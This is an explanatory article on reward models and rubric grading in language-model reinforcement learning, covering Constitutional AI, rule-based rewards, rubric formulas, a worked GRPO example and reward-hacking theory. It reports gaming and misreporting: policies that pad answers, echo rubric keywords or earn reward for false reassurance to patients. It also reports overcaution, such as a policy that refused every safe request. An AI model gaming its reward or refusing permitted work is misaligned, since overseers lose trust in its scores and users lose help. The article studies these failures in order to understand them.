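# Instruction-conditioned reward models and rubric grading in language model reinforcement learning

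## What it means for a reward to depend on the stated goal

An instruction-conditioned reward model scores an AI system's output against a goal stated in words. The goal may be a user's instruction, a general principle such as "prefer the more cautious answer", or a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one particular task. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, chiefly to train language models on work such as medical advice, legal memos and summaries, which can't be checked against a final number or a set of tests the way answers in mathematics or programming can. For a letter to a patient, for example, developers write down what a good letter should contain and have a second model grade each attempt against that text.

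### Policy, reward and goal

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that produces an answer or an action for each input, by scoring what the policy produces. For a language model, the input is a prompt x and the output is an answer y. A reward function assigns each answer a number, r(x, y), which is the training algorithm's only measure of how good the answer is. The algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

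A goal-conditioned reward has one more input, the stated goal g, and becomes r(x, y, g). The same answer to the same material can then score high under one goal and low under another. Suppose x is a radiologist's report on a chest scan. It describes a 6-millimetre nodule in the right lung, probably harmless, and recommends a second scan in six months. The answer y reads: "Your scan shows a small spot on the lung. Spots like this are usually harmless. We would like to scan you again in six months to be sure." Under the instruction "write a short, reassuring summary for the patient", a sensible grader might give it 0.9 out of 1. Under "summarise the findings for the surgeon, with all measurements", the same three sentences might earn 0.2, because the size and position of the nodule are missing. (The scores are invented.)

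With language models, the two notations overlap because the prompt x usually contains the instruction, so r(x, y) can also depend on the goal. Adding g gives the standard its own input, so a developer can hold x and y fixed, rewrite g and see how the score changes. The goal text can also contain information that the policy never sees. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and science questions, giving the policy only the question and the grading model the rubric.

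### From goal states to goals in words

Rewards that vary with a goal are older than language models. Much of reinforcement learning relies on a value function, which estimates how much reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards. The Horde architecture of 2011 kept a separate value function for each goal, according to *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020). *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced these with a single function V(s, g) that takes both the state and the goal as inputs. In the paper's simplest case, a goal is a state, such as a square in a maze, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering it and 0 otherwise. After training on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, the function also guided the agent to goals in the fourth room.

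*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes the same arrangement in terms of rewards. Every goal has its own reward function, the goal stays fixed for a whole episode, and the policy receives the goal along with the current state. An agent can then reuse old experience under new goals, since a walk that missed its target still shows how to reach the square where it ended. This relabelling is safe because checking whether the state equals the goal requires no interpretation. Schaul and colleagues wrote that they would "side-step the thorny issue of where goals come from" and how to represent them.

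Goals stated in language raise that issue again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) describes agents whose instructions may specify actions, states to reach or whole ways of behaving. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) turned commands into reward functions using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of the desired behaviour. The learned rewards carried over to new tasks and new simulated environments, where a policy that learned directly from the commands performed poorly. This is an argument for putting the language into the reward, but comparing two states is then no longer enough to determine success. In current systems, another model usually decides whether a result fits the words. This model is usually called the judge, though some papers call it a "verifier" or "grader".

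### Reward models and the standard they leave unstated

Before judges that read the goal became common, developers mostly used reward models learned from human comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, started from tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which nobody knows how to write down a suitable reward. A simple hand-written formula, they pointed out, often produces behaviour that maximises the formula and still fails to satisfy the person who wrote it. So they showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward function to the choices. If R1 and R2 are the predicted rewards summed over the two clips, the model's estimate is

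P(a person prefers clip 1) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)).

The authors compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

The raters in that study worked from a one- or two-sentence description of each task. The description stated the goal, but the reward function took only the agent's observations and actions as input, so a different goal would have required a new set of comparisons.

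*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to language. The researchers collected human choices between pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, trained a reward model r(x, y) to predict the choices, and then trained a policy to raise the predicted score. They defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to somebody who can read only the summary, and they gave labellers detailed instructions and answered their questions. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

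Even so, much was left undecided, including how to trade off length against coverage, which the paper calls an arbitrary decision. The policies learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length reduced people's preference for the larger model's summaries over the human-written ones by about five points, to roughly 65%. When labellers rated coverage, accuracy and coherence separately, coverage showed the largest gain. The reward could not have revealed this because it is one number for the whole summary, and a high score may go to a terse, exact summary or to a long, thorough one. The labellers' instructions stated the standard in words, but the finished reward model encodes it in billions of parameters, where no one can simply change "thorough" to "brief". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as compression,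 in which many context-dependent values are reduced to a single uncalibrated figure.

Principles and rubrics put the standard back into text. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) compares a constitution, meaning a set of principles that apply to all prompts, to a prior belief about what matters in an answer, and a rubric to that belief updated for a particular prompt. Each item in a rubric is a criterion, and a judge typically decides whether an answer meets it. Criteria have weights, and some rubrics include negative weights that subtract points for errors. HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinicians' questions, has 1,135 physician-written criteria for 525 conversations, according to *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026). Mahmoud and colleagues say rubrics are appealing because people can read and adjust the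 standard, whereas a reward model has to represent "overall quality" implicitly. They add that a rubric is still a stand-in for what its writer wants.

### Three gaps between the wish and the score

The intended goal is what the person who wrote the instruction or rubric wanted, whether or not the text expresses it. Errors can enter at three points between that goal and the final score, and the instruction "write a short, reassuring summary for the patient" illustrates all three.

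A goal can be underspecified when it leaves out something the writer cares about. This instruction doesn't mention accuracy or the second scan. The reply "Your scan looks fine and there is nothing to worry about" meets every stated requirement because it is short, reassuring and addressed to the patient, but a patient who believes it may skip the follow-up.

The goal can also be ambiguous. "Short" might mean two sentences or a page, and "reassuring" might mean a calm tone or good news. A doctor who meant the tone would want the nodule mentioned gently, but a judge that scores for good news will rate the answer that omits it higher.

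The judge can also make errors. Suppose the doctor has fixed the instruction by adding a rubric, and one criterion is "tells the patient to have a second scan in six months". An answer containing only "we will keep an eye on this" does not meet the criterion, so a judge that gives it credit is wrong. A judge is also wrong if it refuses credit to a letter written in September that includes "please come back for another scan in March", because March is six months later.

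Showing the unwanted answer to the person who wrote the goal can help distinguish underspecification, ambiguity and judge error. If they say "I forgot to ask for that", the goal was probably underspecified. If they say "that is not what I meant by the word", it was probably ambiguous. If they say "but the answer doesn't do that", the judge probably made an error. The distinctions are sometimes unclear. A judge can only be wrong about a criterion with a settled meaning, so when the wording allows two readings, two careful judges may disagree without either being wrong.

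*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of underspecification from a real training set. The question was about preventing stroke in an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat. The model-written rubric had no criterion to penalise an answer that gave the patient one point for age instead of two on the stroke-risk scale and chose a reduced dose of a blood thinner that the dosing rule did not justify. After the researchers' system added criteria for both errors, the average reward for the policy's answers to this question fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

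The same paper reports 12,147 cases, from tasks in medicine, law, finance and science, in which the answer with the highest rubric score lost to a lower-scoring one when a judge compared the two without the rubric. In about a third of these cases, the top-scoring answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalised. Ambiguous wording in the rubric, such as "mentions in some way", accounted for 29%. In another 14%, the rubric was wrong or out of date, or required one of several acceptable conventions. These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often rubrics fail. Language models wrote all the rubrics and sorted all the cases.

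Expert-written rubrics appear to have the same faults, although the measurements are unreliable. Dixit and Hosseini had five language models look for flaws in the HealthBench Professional rubrics. By majority vote, the models judged that 89.1% of the rubrics lacked a criterion for something the conversation implied, and that 16.4% of the criteria used subjective terms without a concrete standard for applying them. But the models agreed little on which criteria were faulty. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) averaged between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the flaw, and no clinician checked the labels. Language models seem better at applying criteria than at finding flaws in them, since agreement was far higher, at 0.74 to 0.88, on the simpler question of whether an answer met a given criterion.

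Mahmoud and colleagues measure judge error separately from faults in the rubric. They keep the answers and the rubric fixed and change only the judge, so any difference in score comes from the judging. They then compare strong judges that use the rubric with strong judges that rate the answers without it. If the two groups prefer different answers, the rubric may be at fault. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable graders in reinforcement learning, concludes from their results that a better judge does not fix a badly specified rubric.

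### Reward hacking

The training reward is the score that the algorithm optimises, and the training judge is the model that supplies it. Reward hacking, or gaming, occurs when the training reward rises but the policy serves the intended goal no better than before, or worse. Wang and colleagues write r* for what the developers want and r̃ for the reward that stands in for it, and they call it hacking when optimisation shifts the policy towards outputs that raise r̃ and lower r*. Their definition is slightly narrower because it excludes cases where the training reward rises and the policy serves the goal just as well as before.

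If vague answers that name every expected topic happen to score well, training makes them more common, without any intent on the model's part. Wang and colleagues connect this pattern with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, high-scoring answers tend to be good. Stronger optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual answers, for which a high score no longer indicates high quality.

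Shan and Shao use the term "linguistic reward hacking" for answers that satisfy a rubric's literal wording but defeat its meaning. Their examples are padding answers in the name of completeness, refusing reasonable requests in the name of safety, and repeating the rubric's own keywords. They attribute all of these to ambiguity and underspecification, but present this explanation as their synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding.

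A gain in training reward therefore cannot show by itself whether the policy improved. If a policy's average rises from two to four criteria met on a rubric of five equal criteria, the answers may have become better, the judge may have started to accept hints in place of statements, or the answers may meet the two extra criteria but also contain new false claims that no criterion covers. Each of these would produce the same reward curve, and more than one can happen at once. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak training judge, the training reward climbed steeply while the score from a panel of stronger judges improved much less and levelled off.

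A drop in reward can also be misleading. When Dai and colleagues' system repaired its rubrics, the average training reward on the same tasks fell from 0.71 to 0.55 for the smaller of their two models. This does not indicate a worse policy, because the repaired rubrics were stricter.

To tell whether a policy improved, researchers need a second measure that training did not optimise. This can be human ratings, a direct check of the outcome where one exists, or a reference judge, which is a stronger or independent model not used in training the policy. The choice of measure determines which errors they can detect. A reference judge using the same rubric will catch the training judge's mistakes, but it has no criterion for anything the rubric leaves out.

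## How an instruction, a principle or a rubric becomes a reward

A written standard can enter the reward at two stages. A judge can use it when scoring each answer, so a change in wording affects the next score. Alternatively, people or a language model can use it to label examples for training a reward model, which then scores answers without being given the standard. Developers have used both methods since 2022, with standards ranging from one sentence for every conversation to twenty criteria for a single medical question.

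### Asking about one rule at a time

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained one judge to apply all of them. The judge is a language model fine-tuned to answer "Yes" or "No". Given a dialogue and one rule, it estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule somewhere in the dialogue. The training labels came from paid raters, who each saw one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and recorded whether it had.

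Raters labeled dialogues more consistently with specific rules than with a general one. Pairs of raters judged the same dialogues against the specific rules and against a single rule forbidding harmful statements. Their agreement beyond chance (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on the general one. Reading the rules also helped the judge detect violations. Given one dialogue with a violation and one without, it would rank them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier trained on the same dialogues that read no rules.

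Under the general rule, raters were free to look for any harm, and in at least 19 of 566 dialogues they found one that no specific rule covered. These are cases of underspecification, and the researchers describe their rules as incomplete.

For reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues averaged the scores for all the rules and added the result to a preference score from a second model trained on people's choices between answers. They rescaled the two scores to a common range before adding them, and also gave small rewards for valid formatting and brevity. The rule and preference scores can conflict, because many of the people who supplied the preferences had never worked with the rules and may have chosen answers that broke them.

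The formula for combining rule scores also determines how much a single violation matters. With an ordinary average over 23 rules, breaking one for certain lowers the score by 1/23, or about 0.04 before rescaling. When Sparrow chooses among several finished answers at run time, it instead uses a geometric mean, which is the 23rd root of the product of the 23 scores. An answer that certainly follows 22 rules and has a 1% chance of following the last scores 0.96 under the ordinary average and 0.82 under the geometric mean. If it has no chance of following the last rule, it scores 0.96 under the average and 0 under the geometric mean.

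### Comparisons made under a constitution

Sparrow's judge needed thousands of human labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, replaced the human labels for harmlessness with labels from a language model. The model reads a conversation, one principle and two possible answers marked A and B, and returns a probability for each letter. One of the principles tells it to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, and drew one at random for each comparison. They found that this gave a more robust reward than using one principle throughout.

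The researchers used these probabilities as training labels for a preference model, which learned from 182,831 such comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The preference model then provided the reward during reinforcement learning by scoring the policy's answers. Its only inputs were the conversation and the answer, so a new standard would have required new comparisons, as with Christiano and colleagues' reward model. A language model can supply those comparisons much more cheaply than human raters can.

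When the labelling model reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually gave one answer a probability close to 1 and the other a probability close to 0. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better than leaving them alone or limiting them to between 20% and 80%. The formula that Christiano and colleagues used for their reward model helps to explain why. A 99% preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, while a 60% preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.4, so the limit preserves which answer is preferred but makes the gap much smaller.

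With too much training, the policies still became harsh towards users who asked harmful questions, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. Users don't want either behaviour, although both look like something the principles favour. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers. They thought this improved the behaviour, but they judged by reading samples and did not measure it.

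### Written rubrics for refusals

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the labelling model to decide what counts as harmful. OpenAI wanted tighter control over which requests its models refuse and in what style. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a judge that reads the policy's answer, a rubric written by people and, optionally, the user's prompt. The rubric is a multiple-choice question whose options might be a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, an answer with disallowed content, and a safe answer that does not refuse. The judge, which is GPT-4 with no extra training, returns the letter of the option that fits.

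Whether a letter earns a reward depends on the prompt. OpenAI rewarded the policy for refusing prompts known to request harmful content and for not refusing prompts known to be safe. Mislabeled prompts are therefore a source of error, separate from the rubric's wording and the judge's reading of it. If a harmless question ends up in the harmful set, the policy will learn to refuse a harmless question even if the judge classifies the refusal correctly.

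Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the multiple-choice question into smaller ones. Their grader, also a language model, reads the prompt, the answer and one yes-or-no statement, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". It returns the probability that the statement is true. Combinations of statements define classes of answer. An ideal refusal, for instance, is one that apologises briefly, declines, and does not lecture. The grader's probabilities for the statements and the classes, between 18 and 23 numbers for each type of request, then enter a weighted sum:

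total reward = helpfulness reward + w1·φ1 + w2·φ2 + … + wN·φN.

Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities and each w is a weight. The helpfulness reward comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons that involved no unsafe requests.

The researchers did not choose the weights by hand. They had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, from ideal to unacceptable, and used their written policy to put the answers in order. They then fitted the weights so that the total reward reproduced this order. For every pair in which answer a should beat answer b, the fitting procedure charges a penalty of

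max(0, 1 + total reward of b − total reward of a),

which disappears once a leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model happens to score a lecturing refusal 0.4 higher than a brief one (an invented figure). The rule terms must then favour the brief refusal by at least 1.4. The weights therefore correct for the habits of one particular reward model, and a developer who replaces that model has to fit them again. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop.

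The accuracy of this sum depends heavily on the grader. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and compared the labels with those of graders of four sizes. The largest grader matched the hand labels about 94% of the time and the smallest 44%.

Mu and colleagues also explain why they put the rules directly into the reward instead of using them to label data, as Bai and colleagues had done. In a parallel run, they trained a reward model on comparisons from human annotators who had detailed instructions. The first policy trained on it refused every safe request in the test set, although the instructions did not require this. The data contained too few examples in which a needless refusal ranked low, so the reward model never learned that refusing could be wrong. A reward model can therefore fail to learn a written rule even when every annotator follows it.

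After the team repaired the data, researchers on the project compared the two policies in a blind evaluation on 353 prompts. The policy trained on human labels produced no disallowed content but needlessly refused 15% of safe prompts. The policy trained with rules avoided disallowed content about 97% of the time and needlessly refused about 3% of safe prompts.

The two companies also set different standards for refusals. Anthropic asked its evaluators to prefer assistants that explain why they object to a request, whereas OpenAI's ideal response to most harmful requests was a short apology and a statement that the model can't help.

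### Judges that write their own principles

People wrote the standard in all of these systems. That works for refusals, where a company has a policy, but a general-purpose judge also has to score answers to requests that nobody has written rules for. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that takes a request and one or more answers and writes principles suited to them. It then critiques each answer under those principles and scores it from 1 to 10.

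Before training this judge, the researchers tested whether such principles help. They gave existing models pairs of answers with a known winner and measured how often each model picked it. The models used no principles, principles they had written themselves, or a filtered set. To make the filtered set, the researchers generated principles with GPT-4o and kept only those that had led it to scores matching the known result.

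| Model and test | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, difficult chat questions | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, following precise instructions | 56.0% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B, difficult chat questions | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, following precise instructions | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that self-written principles barely help and that filtered ones help considerably. The first claim holds in three of the four rows, but Gemma, the smaller model, gained five points on the chat questions from its own principles. The filter used the answer key, so the gain from filtering shows that useful principles exist for these questions and that GPT-4o sometimes writes them, but not that a judge could recognise them without already knowing which answer is better. Some of Gemma's gain from filtered principles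 may also come from a stronger model having written them.

The researchers trained the judge to write better principles. They used GRPO, rewarding it with 1 when its highest score went to the known best answer and −1 otherwise. The trained judge averaged 69.9% on a set of benchmarks, and 67.5% when the researchers left out the principle-writing step. Running the judge 32 times on each question and adding up the scores raised the average to 71.0%. Using another model to discard the less reliable runs raised it to 72.8%.

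All of these figures measure how well the judge picks between existing answers, and the paper leaves training a policy with the judge to future work. The judge writes its principles after seeing the answers, which would matter in training because its standard can change with the answers it grades. A policy that learned to write confident, well-organised answers might lead the judge to adopt confidence and organisation as principles.

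### Criteria for a single prompt

A rubric written in advance for one prompt fixes the standard before any answer exists. Once the judge has decided which desired criteria the answer meets and which negatively weighted faults it commits, the reward is

r = (weights of desired criteria met + absolute weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights).

The result ranges from 0, for an answer that meets no criteria and commits every fault, to 1, for an answer that meets every criterion and commits no faults. An empty answer earns slightly more than 0 if the rubric lists any faults, because it avoids them all.

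In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this formula to train models on medical and science questions. Their rubrics have 7 to 20 items, each labelled essential (with a weight of 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9). They phrase each pitfall as something to avoid, such as "the response avoids misinformation", so an answer receives the weight if it avoids the fault. They point out that a rubric with a single criterion, "matches the known correct answer", gives the reward that developers already use for mathematics, so their method extends it.

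The formula treats all points as interchangeable. With these labels, an answer that falls into a pitfall loses 0.9, but it can make up the loss by satisfying one more essential item, or one more important item and one more optional item.

### Separate verdicts or one overall score

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without a formula. The judge reads the question, the answer and the whole rubric with its labels, then returns one rating from 1 to 10. They rescale this rating to between 0 and 1. They call this method implicit aggregation, as opposed to the explicit aggregation of separate verdicts. It did somewhat better in their training runs.

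With a separate verdict for each criterion, a developer can see which verdicts changed when the reward for a medical answer rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and can read the passages that earned the credit. Some judges have to supply those passages. A judge prompt in *OPD Before RL* (2026) requires a verdict on every criterion, with one or two exact quotations and their line numbers when the support is in a particular line. A script then checks the quotations against the answer. It can catch an invented quotation, but it can't check whether a genuine one meets the criterion. The prompt also requires two verdicts on each item. The first applies the criterion as written, and the second can withhold credit from text that only appears to meet a positive criterion. The second verdict makes no change to criteria with negative points.

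Grading each criterion separately requires someone to set the weights before seeing the answers, and no fixed weight suits every case. Recommending the wrong dose might be a minor error in one answer and a fatal one in another, but both answers lose the same number of points. A judge that gives one overall score can take this difference into account. It can also ignore the rubric's priorities, let one impressive paragraph influence how it grades everything else, or give credit for qualities the rubric never mentions, and a reader can't tell from a single number which of these happened. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but brittle, and leave the choice to whoever applies the method.

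A judge can also use a rubric to choose between two answers without scoring either. *OpenRubrics* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a view, backed by a recent source, on whether capturing carbon dioxide from the air is a significant financial venture. The rubric marks several requirements as "hard rules". The judge bases its decision almost entirely on the most objective one, that the answer must explicitly take a position, and rejects the answer that doesn't. Other judges had preferred that answer because they wrongly believed that the competing answer lacked a date.

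### Where the criteria come from

The most direct way to get a rubric is to have experts write it. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, and Gunjal and colleagues used some of these rubrics for training. Their two main training sets contain about 20,000 prompts each, however, and having experts write a rubric for every prompt would be expensive.

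For those sets, a language model wrote each rubric from the question and a reference answer, which stood in for the expert. In the paper's experiments, rubrics written with a reference answer worked better than those written without one. But the rubric also inherits the reference answer's faults. If the reference recommends one of two equally good drugs, the model may write a criterion that requires that drug, and the judge will then mark down a correct answer that names the other. Dai and colleagues' count of rubric failures, described in the previous section, includes cases of this type.

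A model can also write the rubric from the instruction alone. This takes the least effort and works for any request, but the criteria for anything the instruction leaves out are guesses. From "write a short, reassuring summary for the patient", the model may well produce criteria for length, tone and plain language, and perhaps for accuracy, since most people want it. It can't infer that this doctor cares most about the second scan unless it is also given the radiologist's report. An underspecified instruction therefore tends to produce an underspecified rubric, even though the rubric is longer and looks more complete.

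Comparisons of answers can fill some of these gaps. If people consistently prefer one answer to another, a model can look for criteria that would explain the preference. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists *OpenRubrics* among the works that draw rubrics from comparisons in this way. The paper's own system, Rubric-ARM, uses the comparisons to train a model that writes rubrics from the prompt alone. A judge then reads the prompt, the rubric and two answers, and predicts which answer people preferred. The rubric writer gets a reward of 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The researchers train the judge and the rubric writer in turns, holding one fixed while the other learns, because training both at once was unstable.

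The rubric writer in this system learns which criteria predict people's choices, and these may differ from the criteria people would endorse. For example, Stiennon and colleagues' raters tended to favour longer summaries. A rubric writer trained on such data could earn its reward by writing rubrics that reward thorough coverage for every prompt, even when the user wanted two lines.

Xu and colleagues train a policy by rewarding answers that the judge prefers to a baseline. For each prompt, the policy produces a baseline answer by always choosing the most probable next word, then several more answers by random sampling. The judge compares each sampled answer with the baseline twice, once in each order, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. The reward is the fraction of these two comparisons that the sampled answer wins (0, 0.5 or 1). Because this measures improvement over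 the policy's own typical answer, an answer can earn 1 while failing half of the rubric if the baseline fails more of it.

All these methods normally finish the rubric before the policy trains on it. Shan and Shao also list systems that revise their criteria during training as the policy's answers change.

### A rubric in GRPO, worked through

GRPO takes the rewards for a group of answers to one prompt and converts each into an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages that answer:

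advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the doctor who wants a letter about the lung scan writes a rubric with four items. The letter should mention the spot on the lung (weight 5), ask the patient to have a second scan in six months (3), and explain that such spots are usually harmless (2). It should not state that the spot is not cancer, because the scan can't rule that out (−2). The absolute weights add up to 12. The policy writes four letters:

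- **A:** "Your scan shows a small spot on the lung. Please have another scan in six months."
- **B:** "Your scan shows a small spot on the lung. Spots like this are usually harmless, and yours is not cancer. Please have another scan in six months."
- **C:** "Your scan shows a small spot on the lung."
- **D:** "You do not have cancer. Please have another scan in six months."

| Letter | Desired criteria met | Fault | Points out of 12 | Reward | Advantage |
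|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | spot, second scan | avoided | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| B | spot, second scan, usually harmless | committed | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| C | spot | avoided | 5 + 2 = 7 | 0.58 | −0.17 |
| D | second scan | committed | 3 | 0.25 | −1.57 |

The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. Letter C earns more than half the available points, but training discourages it slightly because the rest of the group scored higher on average.

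Letters A and B tie. B's sentence about harmless spots gains the two points that its false promise loses, so training reinforces both letters equally, including B's false promise. With a weight of −1 for the fault, B would win by 0.91 to 0.82. With −4, A would win by 0.86 to 0.71. The doctor probably thinks of −2 as a penalty for a false promise, but a letter can offset it by meeting any other criterion worth two points. A judge that gave one overall score might put A well ahead because a false promise is serious, or put B ahead because it is the most complete, and the rubric doesn't determine which.

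The tie would remain if the formula counted faults differently. Some rubrics subtract points for faults committed instead of adding points for faults avoided, and divide by the positive weights only. The four rewards then become 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, but the advantages stay the same. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its spread, which cancels any constant added to all the rewards and any factor multiplying them. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the advantages, unless a developer also sets negative totals to zero.

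A single judge error has a larger effect. If the judge overlooks the false promise in letter B, B's reward rises to 1. The advantages of A and B become 0.59 and 1.18, so B gets twice as much reinforcement as the honest letter.

This group as a whole still trains the policy to avoid the promise, because D also contains it and has by far the lowest advantage. But D scores badly mainly for what it leaves out, and the policy will stop writing letters like C and D as it improves. Once it writes only letters like A and B, every reward in the group is 0.83 and every advantage is zero, so the rubric no longer discourages the policy from telling patients that they don't have cancer.

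## Theory: what follows when the written goal is incomplete

For years before developers began training on rubrics, researchers had studied when a proxy reward can damage the intended goal. Most formal results concern simple simulated agents or learned reward models, and the assumptions behind these results don't always hold for a judge that grades text against a rubric.

### When a reward can be hacked

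Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions by how they rank policies. Let J1(π) be the average intended reward that a policy π earns, and J2(π) its average training reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′).

The training reward and the intended reward are hackable if there are two policies, π′ and π, such that moving from π′ to π raises the training reward but serves the intended goal less well. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

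"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. As a rough rule, omissions are safe as long as everything left out matters less in total than any single thing included. A rubric can easily break this rule by omitting something essential, since an answer can then score higher by replacing it with an optional detail that the rubric rewards.

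The robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

A rubric can rank every response correctly and still favor a worse policy. Suppose a doctor values three possible letters at 1, 0.6 and 0, and the rubric scores them 1, 0.5 and 0. A policy that always writes the middle letter has an intended reward of 0.6 and a training reward of 0.5. A policy that writes the best letter 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time gets 0.55 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the training reward and lowers the intended one. To rule this out, the rubric would also have to match the relative gaps between the doctor's values. The problem remains even among policies close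 to the best possible training reward.

Useful unhackable rewards do exist when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original proof of this by adding a condition on how the policies' behaviour differs. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find such a reward. The impossibility result doesn't apply exactly to language models either, since a network with a fixed number of parameters can't produce every possible distribution over answers. The three-letter case requires only that training can shift probability among three letters.

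More seriously, the definition ignores the size of the harm. In the three-letter case the doctor loses 0.05, and the policy with the highest training reward is also the one the doctor likes best. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. This definition covers only training rewards that correlate with the intended reward on the answers of a reference policy, such as the policy before training. Such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it serves the intended goal worse than the reference policy. The three-letter rubric is not hackable in this sense.

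### Attributes that compete for space

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an incomplete reward causes serious harm. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, which all draw on a shared resource, and the agent's reward includes only some of them. If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could earn a higher reward by moving some of the resource from an omitted attribute to an included one.

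Suppose a letter to a patient must be exactly 100 words long. The reward covers the explanation of the scan but not the follow-up instructions. If n words go to the explanation, the other 100 − n go to follow-up. To represent diminishing returns, let each part be worth the square root of its length. The training reward is then √n, and the intended value is √n + √(100 − n).

| Words of explanation | Words of follow-up | Training reward | Intended value |
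|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The letter improves at first because the original explanation was too short. Beyond 50 words, the training reward keeps rising while the letter gets worse, and it ends up worse than it was before training.

The result depends on how much the unnamed attribute matters. If follow-up counted for only a fifth as much, the intended value would rise from 6.3 to 10.0, close to the best possible 10.2, even though the letter would contain no follow-up instructions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem therefore requires, roughly, that pushing the attributes far enough in any direction ends in something impossible or undesirable, and that at least one unnamed attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage. Follow-up instructions can be worse than absent, for example if the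 letter tells the patient not to come back.

The proof also assumes that any increase in a named attribute raises the reward, which isn't true of many rubrics. If a judge marks "explains the finding" as met after 40 words, a longer explanation doesn't raise the reward, so the policy has no reason to cut the follow-up to make room for it. The policy has a reason to cut the follow-up again when a rubric has enough criteria to fill the letter, as can happen when most of them are presence-based (rewarding an answer for containing something), or when the judge gives a rating from 1 to 10 and rates fuller explanations higher.

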